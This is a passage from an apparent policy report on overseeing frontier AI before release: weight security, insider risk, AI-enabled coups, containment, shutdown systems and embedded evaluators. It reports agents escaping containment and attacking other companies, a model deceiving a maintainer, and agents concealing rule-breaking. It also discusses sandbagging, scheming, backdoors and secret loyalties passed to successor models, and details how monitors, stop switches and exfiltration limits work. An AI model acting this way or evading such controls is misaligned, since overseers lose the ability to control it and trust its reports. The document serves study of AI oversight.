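He concludes, contrary to what many supporters of early oversight would expect, that delaying public release without also slowing internal use may increase the danger, because the developer's private lead grows while everyone else has less to study and defend themselves with. He thinks Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. He admits that public release would help other companies speed up their AI research, which may be its biggest drawback, and that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. He is far from confident that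 earlier release is better overall.

AI models already help build later ones in a limited way. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on text generated by other models, and Claude writes most of the company's new production code. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview lists poisoned training data and hidden code backdoors among the ways a misaligned model could help future models. The company judged Mythos Preview's overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for earlier models.

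Experiments show that such tampering is at least technically possible. AI Frontiers mentions a 2024 study in which researchers built models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved when they encountered a particular trigger. In a 2023 study, as few as 100 poisoned examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. People planted the behaviour in both cases. A model that did the same to its successor would need a goal that lasted across many tasks and a chance to act on it unnoticed.

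### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the danger from people who might use AI to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, but plotters would not have to persuade AI systems that could do the same work. The plotters could be heads of state or military officers, but they could also be the leaders of an AI company.

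Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three sources of risk. An organisation could build AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader instead of to the law. Someone could give systems a secret loyalty that survives testing, and those systems could pass it on to later generations or carry it into the armed forces. A few people could also have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons. This last risk is most closely tied to sole control. The plotters would have thousands of expert assistants, and their opponents would have weaker ones or none.

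One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks that a coup attempt using AI would also help a misaligned AI take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their systems with the decisive work and could not easily ask other people to monitor those systems.

Both accounts depend on one organisation's lead becoming large and lasting. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and its internal model doubles the speed of its research while the rival continues at the old pace. After a year it would be fifteen months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. If the rival's internal model speeds up its research just as much, the leader gains no time, although each month now contains more progress. Several companies use their models for research, so the lead would grow this way only if one company's research sped up more than the others'. The leader would then have to turn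 its advantage into something rivals couldn't get just by catching up, such as control of most of the world's chips or of a government.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A developer's staff use its best model before anyone else can | Observed repeatedly |
| Internal models help to build their successors | Observed |
| Internal agents break rules and occasionally conceal it | Observed, but rare in the cases that Anthropic measured |
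| A model deliberately gives its own goals to its successor | Conjecture; in experiments, people have planted hidden behaviour |
| One developer's research pulls far ahead of everyone else's | Conjecture |
| AI replaces the people whose cooperation a coup would need | Conjecture |
| The AI system or the plotters defeat a government and keep power | Conjecture |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. They decline to calculate a probability, but if the four conjectural steps in the table formed a single chain, and each had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be about 6%. The even chances are only an illustration, and a takeover by an AI system would not need the same steps as a human coup.

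Narayanan and Kapoor would put the odds of an AI takeover much lower. They doubt that AI can become far more capable than people using AI, and they expect existing institutions to keep control of important decisions. But they worry about concentrated power, and they oppose restricting AI to a few trusted companies partly because that would concentrate power further. They are closer to Lifland on this issue than on AI in general.

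### Easiest to stop, hardest to check

While only the developer controls a model, a government that wants to stop it has just one company to deal with. But the government depends on that company to learn what the model does, or even that it exists, so it is hard to know whether the model should be stopped. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can study the model, but nobody can withdraw it. If the company instead offers the model as a hosted service, outsiders can test how it behaves and the company can still shut it down.

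The Fable 5 recall shows how much a regulator may depend on outside users. If the model had been available only to Anthropic's staff, Amazon's researchers could not have reported the jailbreak that led to the recall.

Giving everyone access would let outsiders inspect the system, but the developer could no longer contain it. Even limited access has risks. A testing company's mistake, for example, let Meta's model onto the internet. METR concedes that keeping a model secret gives it some protection from theft. Oversight before release therefore has to give access to enough outsiders to check the developer's account, but not so many that the developer can no longer contain the system.

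The time before release is also very short. Mythos Preview had its limited release six weeks after its first internal use, and an official who learned of the model from the March leak would have had twelve days. If METR had begun a study as long as its later eleven-week assessment on the day that staff got the model, it would have finished in mid-May, about five weeks after the announcement. The 24-hour review was shorter still, and to take part, an outside evaluator would have needed tests, security clearance and permission to enter before the model was ready.

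Nobody can write a law, hire specialists and negotiate access to confidential systems in six weeks, so all of this has to be done before anyone knows which model it will apply to. The specialists would rarely be idle, because developers keep replacing their internal models.

Given these objections, the argument supports a narrower conclusion, that oversight of a highly capable system should begin before the developer gives it wide internal use and continue after release. Release is too late to prevent an internal agent from breaking into another company, or to find out what a model has contributed to its successor. A developer also can't recall a model after publishing its weights. But it can still switch off a hosted service after release, and many faults will appear only once the public starts using the system. This conclusion rests on incidents that have already happened, so it doesn't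 depend on Lifland's scenario or the possibility of an AI-enabled coup. It doesn't establish that oversight matters *most* before release. For fraud, bad medical advice and other harms that grow with the number of users, regulators may well do more good after release.

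## Keeping the only copies secure

A developer can stop every copy of an unreleased model only while nobody else has one. Its control can fail if an outsider steals the weights, if an employee takes or misuses the model, or if the model acts outside the environment the developer set for it. A defence against one of these may not work against the others.

### Thieves, insiders and the model itself

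Stealing a model saves the cost of training it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 78 million dollars would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Besides the weights, a thief needs only hardware and the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The theft may also go unnoticed, because a skilled attacker can copy the file without changing the original, as SecurityWeek points out.

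An insider may be able to misuse the model without copying its weights. An employee who is allowed to use the model can give it a harmful task through the normal channels, and encrypting the weights doesn't prevent that. The developer needs records of who asked the model to do what, and someone other than that employee has to read them.

Insiders can also be careless, and they don't always work for the developer. In July 2025 a staff member at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's xAI, according to AI Frontiers. The French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model that came close to GPT-4. RAND lists this case alongside the leak of Meta's LLaMA.

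A model that escapes its limits starts inside the developer's systems, because the developer has already given it a computer to work on and often tools and code. The models that attacked Hugging Face stayed on OpenAI's machines and attacked from there, without stealing their own weights. OpenAI could therefore still shut them down, but it was no longer deciding what they worked on.

Even if a company protected its weights perfectly, its training methods would still be exposed. A later RAND report explains that a company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its research insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. A rival with that knowledge would still have to pay for its own training run.

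### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave companies and governments a common scale for the security of model weights. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose head co-wrote the report. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and each security level (SL) is meant to withstand the class in its row and those above it.

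| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
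| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those bodies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and roughly averaged their opinions to score how easily each class of attacker could carry out each attack. Waiting to see whether a billion-dollar attack fails can't establish that a company has reached SL5.

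Public statements from 2025 indicate that developers were well below the highest security levels. Google wrote in the model card for Gemini 2.5 that the model had "been aligned with RAND SL2". This is Google's description of its own security, and SL2 is not meant to stop a criminal group or an insider. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the stronger security it was introducing with Claude Opus 4 was aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which leaves out most of what SL4 and SL5 cover. In August 2025, AI Frontiers concluded that outsiders could not tell exactly which level each company had reached.

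In 2026 the details of the top level, SL5, were still being worked out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a proposed standard for AI data centres, describes SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers. According to AI Frontiers, the full set of protections, which might require networks with no outside connection, would cost too much for any single company.

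Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests that Anthropic was not satisfied either. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. It could mean that Anthropic's security had been poor, or that the company had started looking much harder for issues, perhaps with the help of its own models.

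### One guarded site or four cloud hosts

Suppose that a developer keeps an unreleased model at a single site, and that attackers have a 2% chance of getting the weights out in any year. If it instead places the model with four cloud hosts, each exactly as secure as the single site, a thief has to succeed only once. If the hosts' weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of a theft somewhere is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

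If the four hosts share the same software flaws, an attacker who can enter one can probably enter all of them, and the combined risk stays closer to 2%. The hosts could also be more secure than the developer's own site, since large cloud companies have long experience with security. But each would have to cut its risk to about 0.5% a year for the four together to be as safe as the single site.

The number of people with access matters in the same way. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or handing them over, the yearly risk that at least one does so is 9.5% with 1,000 people and 0.5% with 50. Requiring two people to approve every copy lowers the risk much further. If 50 people act independently, the chance that at least two turn dishonest in the same year is about 1 in 80,000.

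But people in a company do not act independently. An executive who chooses the 50, or who can order any two of them to approve a request, can defeat the rule alone. In that case a small group is worse than a large one, because fewer people could notice or refuse.

| | One guarded site | Four cloud hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of theft, at 2% per site | 2% | Up to 7.8% |
| Effect of one successful theft | The thief has the whole model | The thief has the whole model |
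| Effect of a fire or power cut | The model may stop entirely | Three hosts can carry on |
| Outsiders who could cut the power if the developer misused the model | Perhaps none | Four hosts, if they knew |

A single site also makes it easier to use the size of the weights file as a defence. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Text needs little bandwidth. If 11,500 running copies each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, they produce about 18 megabits a second. A limit of 20 megabits a second would let all of that text through, but a thief who took over the entire connection would need a week to send a file the size of K3's. Serving the public with 200,000 copies would take about 320 megabits a second, and at that rate a thief could send the same file in 11 hours.

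A developer can isolate a model more fully before release than after, which makes it easier to secure. RAND notes that commercial models have to be online almost constantly, which limits how far a company can isolate them. An OpenAI job advertisement describes running its models with large cloud companies, in rented data-centre space and through other outside operators. An unreleased model with a few thousand users doesn't need all of these providers.

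Few people who use a model need to read the file that holds its weights. RAND recommends interfaces that let staff run a model but not copy its weights. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was cutting back "standing privileges", permissions that stay on when nobody is using them. This limits what a dishonest employee can reach, or a model that gets hold of an employee's account.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

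After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI closed many of the connections that its models might use to reach the internet during training and tests. It left some open for jobs such as keeping logs and checking identities.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run was working on a research question that involved searching for information. It was supposed to be offline, but it found a gap in the network's configuration and used it to send a question to another company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member responded three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the run's automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's rules from August gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing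 a run.

Asking a chatbot a question is a much less serious offence than breaking into another company. But this happened during ordinary training, two months after OpenAI had started strengthening its defences, and nobody had asked the model to attack anything.

OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the training run that had produced the agent and planned to start again with better alignment training. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company also held back a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By late October the company had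 told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The main change was to train frontier models with no internet access at all. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "building an offline world". The fullest account of the new arrangements outside the company's own documents is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. It describes three barriers, one inside another:

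- a sandbox that limits what the model is allowed to do
- a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath
- a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet

OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models try to break out. The models found weaknesses in almost all of the services that still had some outside connection, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Bloomberg story. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws, tightened its network rules and told the suppliers concerned. It is reassuring that the search found so many flaws, but rather alarming that they were there. A more capable model might also find flaws that today's models missed.

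### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. Once someone decides to stop a job, the output ends within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because machines store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The system acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program.

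If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too. Researchers lose time when this happens, but the design also prevents a model from keeping itself running by disabling the off switch.

At 50 tokens a second, one copy writes 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, and it could have written 450,000 in the two and a half hours that the September run continued. The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act, so even with a perfect stop system, that agent might have had 18 minutes between its first message and the first human response. OpenAI now wants the monitoring to stop a job automatically as soon as it detects internet access, without waiting for a person. An automatic shutdown was also supposed to work on 20 September, so the new one will need regular testing.

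Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it was checking. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems.

The offline rule applies only to research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates this stage from internal deployment, when the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and then relies mostly on the model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring. The strongest containment therefore ends while the developer still has sole control. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, so safety during internal deployment depends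 a good deal on how well that review predicts the model's behaviour with far fewer restrictions.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would begin pre-training its next generation of models in January 2027 instead of November 2026, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if needed.

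Improving security before training a new model makes sense as protection against theft, because a company that trains first has to guard the new weights with its old defences.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow. These are real sacrifices, but outsiders cannot tell whether six weeks is enough, because Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory progress by January.

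One of its other precautions works in the opposite direction. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers are better at preventing misuse. That protects the public from misuse, but it may also lengthen the time for which a few guarded copies are the only ones. (A separate rule, a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, limits what the company does with it in the meantime.)

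### Letting inspectors in without letting the model out

Each inspector is one more person who might leak something, and the proportional increase in risk is largest where the company has given the fewest people access. In the earlier example, if 50 staff had access, adding ten inspectors with the same access would raise the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.6%. If 1,000 staff had access, the proportional increase would be very small. A company that has worked to get down to 50 people may resent the added risk, but nobody except the inspectors is likely to catch an executive who can overrule all 50.

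*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines the trade-off between audit quality and security. Giving auditors technical access, for example to logs, code and the model itself, improves audits but increases security risk. Auditors on the company's own staff expose fewer secrets to outsiders but have more trouble proving their independence. The paper favours having a chief auditor inside the company who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists with different levels of access.

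It also names several ways to limit the exposure. With tiered access, an auditor checking who may approve a release sees the relevant policies and minutes but not the code. In a clean room, the auditor studies sensitive material in a controlled place and leaves it there. Access can also expire after a set time or allow only a set number of requests. None of these gives an inspector a copy of the weights, and few inspections would need one. Someone checking whether the weights are secure mostly needs to see the access lists, the alerts and how staff responded to the alerts.

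Limits like these can also weaken an inspection. An auditor with two weeks of access may miss a problem that arises in the third week, and a company that decides each document's tier can withhold the most embarrassing ones. A limit on the number of requests makes rare faults hard to find, because they may take millions of conversations to appear.

Security plans create a similar conflict, since publishing them in detail would help attackers. RAND accepts that companies must keep some of this information private, but warns that one security team's peculiar view of the dangers could have effects far beyond its own company. RAND's security levels partly resolve this conflict. A company can say that it aims to withstand criminal groups and insiders without revealing the details of its defenses. An assessor with access can then check those defenses and publish only whether the claim holds.

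## Access for evaluators, governments and chosen customers

An assessor can check only what the developer lets them see. In 2026 developers nearly always set the terms of access. Some outsiders could only send a model questions, while others worked inside the developer's offices and read its internal records.

### What each kind of access can show

The most basic access lets testers send the model queries and read its answers. A single success proves that the model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have asked badly, a safeguard may have blocked the answer, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

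It also matters when evaluators get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Access to checkpoints helps. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the version it was about to launch.

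A model's written reasoning can show that it is sandbagging or scheming (secretly working against its developer) even when its answers look normal. OpenAI let several organisations read GPT-5's reasoning to check for this, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models are getting harder to oversee, partly because they solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. Access to the reasoning alone will therefore reveal less about newer models, and evaluators will need training records and logs of the models' actions more than they do now.

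Testing a version without safeguards shows what a model could do for someone who got past them. OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version of GPT-5 that answered any request, and asked them to try their own biological scenarios. The experts scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Such a test can't show how well the safeguards work, so OpenAI's cybersecurity and biology testers also tried models with the safeguards on.

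Internal documents and logs show how the company runs the model. Gomez and colleagues divide this information into four classes:

- structural, such as policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as internal reports and the design of controls
- operational, such as incident records and staff interviews
- technical, such as logs, code and monitoring systems

Evaluators can learn from a policy who should approve a release, but they need an incident record or a log to find out whether that person did. They also depend on the company to hand over the right documents. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A company could answer every question truthfully and still not mention a document that the evaluator didn't know to ask for.

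Logs are far too long for people to read in full. If an evaluator can read 20,000 tokens an hour, six evaluators can read about a million in a working day. The 11,500 running copies in the earlier example write that much in under two seconds. Evaluators therefore have to search the logs with software or take a sample. If they check n randomly chosen records for a particular fault and find none, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of all records. With 30,000 clean records, that is fewer than about one in 10,000. The formula assumes a random sample, so it doesn't work if the company picked the records.

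Evaluators can learn from staff about problems that nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". But employees may misremember events or worry about their jobs.

An evaluator could also have the power to delay or veto a release. This gives the company a reason to take the findings seriously, though the evaluator learns nothing more about the model from it. The US government used this kind of power against Fable 5 in June 2026. The private evaluators who entered AI companies later that year could publish their findings and complain to senior people. But Transluce, which has published the most detailed terms of any of them, has no say over releases under those terms.

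Gomez and colleagues expect tests of a model to go out of date quickly as new models and jailbreaks appear, while checks on who makes decisions stay current for longer. They cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, and it can repeat the assessment at intervals regardless of when anyone releases a model.

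### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models.

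METR's team had started by 15 October, when Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

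METR sent six people to work in Anthropic's offices, using the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Working on Anthropic's machines may also reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to some public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

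Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research began before the October announcement, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted the report extensively, saying it did so to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

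METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. It included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent editing, because readers know where the gaps are. But METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether they would have chosen the same interpretation as METR.

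Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised a similar problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators of this kind of risk have to rely much more on judgement than accountants, who can check a company's books against accepted rules, so other researchers need to see the evidence to develop better methods. Redactions that protect a company's trade secrets can also slow that work.

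### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's promise on 12 September with a similar one. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about how managers made a decision.

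On 16 November OpenAI announced its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab). Most of the OpenAI terms in the table below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

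| Arrangement | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks and safety practices | Six people with access like an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
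| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | Checkpoints and records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Help monitor and debug training runs | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning | OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

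The last restriction on Transluce would prevent it from publishing a serious fault it found in a model that only OpenAI controlled, such as the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's management would know about the fault, and so would the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete findings, but the public would have to rely on the committee.

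Some of OpenAI's earlier contracts had a similar effect. In excerpts the company published in 2025, a model's outputs are confidential if the model is still unreleased on the proposed publication date, and an assessor needs OpenAI's written permission to disclose them. So the longer a company keeps a model internal, the longer it can usually keep findings about it private.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that the November programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. Von Arx complained that the assessors had very narrow tasks, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, replied that OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers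 use. A spokesperson said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

The terms support the critics' central point. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and the company admitted them voluntarily. The access is also deep in some respects. METR can choose its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and look for failures that the company's monitors missed, which no test of a finished model would allow.

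Other evaluators could usefully copy a term that Transluce negotiated with OpenAI, because it makes a company's refusals public, even when the company wants to hide something. Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

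Evaluators who interview staff need them to feel free to talk. On 9 October, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

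The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. According to NPR, they also worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When the company announced the November programme, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

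The two accounts may describe the same conduct. Someone who briefs an outside evaluator must constantly decide what to pass on, and a message that Korbak considered part of the job could still have broken OpenAI's rules. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules to judge whether the company was right to dismiss anyone. Korbak was correct that the November terms gave assessors less than Altman had promised, but that doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed the three.

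The dismissals could make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. The November rules are clearer about who may talk. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may speak to Apollo's team, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation can begin. An employee who wants to report a manager privately might therefore say nothing. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list.

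Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from rumours and careless remarks, but it lets the company hold back inconvenient facts that only its staff can supply. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

### Testing by governments

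The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI worked with both on o3 in 2025. Later that year it published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. It also mentioned its work with the two institutes but did not give the terms. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its future models as part of settling the Fable 5 dispute.

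A government tester may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a private evaluator doesn't. It can also pass its findings to officials who can act on them. But officials may have reasons to keep the results secret, and a government that wants to use a model itself is not a neutral judge of it.

Government testing carries some of the same risks as company testing. During the UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, the model deceived a real software maintainer.

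Government and private testing are not entirely separate. METR lists the UK institute as both a partner and a funder, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. If METR and the UK institute reach the same conclusion about a model, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected organisations.

### Early access for chosen customers

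In a limited release, a developer gives selected outsiders access to a model for their own work. Under Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the project as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

The partners had 63 days before Fable 5 came out. Suppose a company needs 45 days to find and repair a serious flaw. A partner that started on the first day would have finished 18 days before the release. A company that had to wait for the release would be exposed for up to 45 days if an attacker found the flaw immediately. Fable 5's safeguards reduced this danger by making it harder for attackers to use the model.

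People outside the project got some of the benefit, because when a partner repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer. Organisations that write their own software gain much less from these repairs, and those that Anthropic didn't choose had to defend that software with weaker models.

Tauschek and Lang report in *Anthropic's "The Briefing"* that, in the two weeks before an event on 5 May, banking regulators in three countries held briefings about Anthropic and the model it had judged too dangerous to release broadly. The regulators had to think about what the model might mean for every bank they supervised, although Anthropic had decided who could use it.

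The US government also affected who got access first. It let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the controls. Foreign organisations had to wait, even if their software was equally vulnerable.

GPT-5.6 also went to chosen customers first, in this case because the government asked OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment and announced a summary of its tests in its *Updates* on 26 June. Apollo Research assessed the model for deception, scheming and sabotage, and its entry for that assessment is dated 9 July. If these dates roughly match the limited and general releases, the partners had a head start of about two weeks, much shorter than Glasswing's.

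With Glasswing, the developer proposed the restriction and could explain it as a way to help defenders. When a government asks for a restriction, the developer may not know the full reason or be free to share it, and a company that fails the vetting may not know whom to ask for a review. In both cases, organisations that already had good relations with the developer or the government were probably better placed to get early access.

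Customers can find faults that evaluators miss, because they use a model on real work. Amazon's researchers, for example, reported the Fable 5 jailbreak. But customers don't see how the developer trained the model or what the copies it runs internally are doing. Customers that depend on early access also have a reason to hold back criticism of the developer.

### How independent are the evaluators?

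METR is funded by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It therefore doesn't need the companies' money, but it still needs access to their models, which it can't buy if a company refuses.

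Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot with OpenAI either, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides the equipment. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Even so, an assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the developer. Goodfire is closest to an ordinary supplier, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than 5 billion dollars, which suggests it values its independence.

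The companies choose who assesses them. OpenAI picked its four organisations, and each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could also use them to keep out its toughest critics.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. He also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

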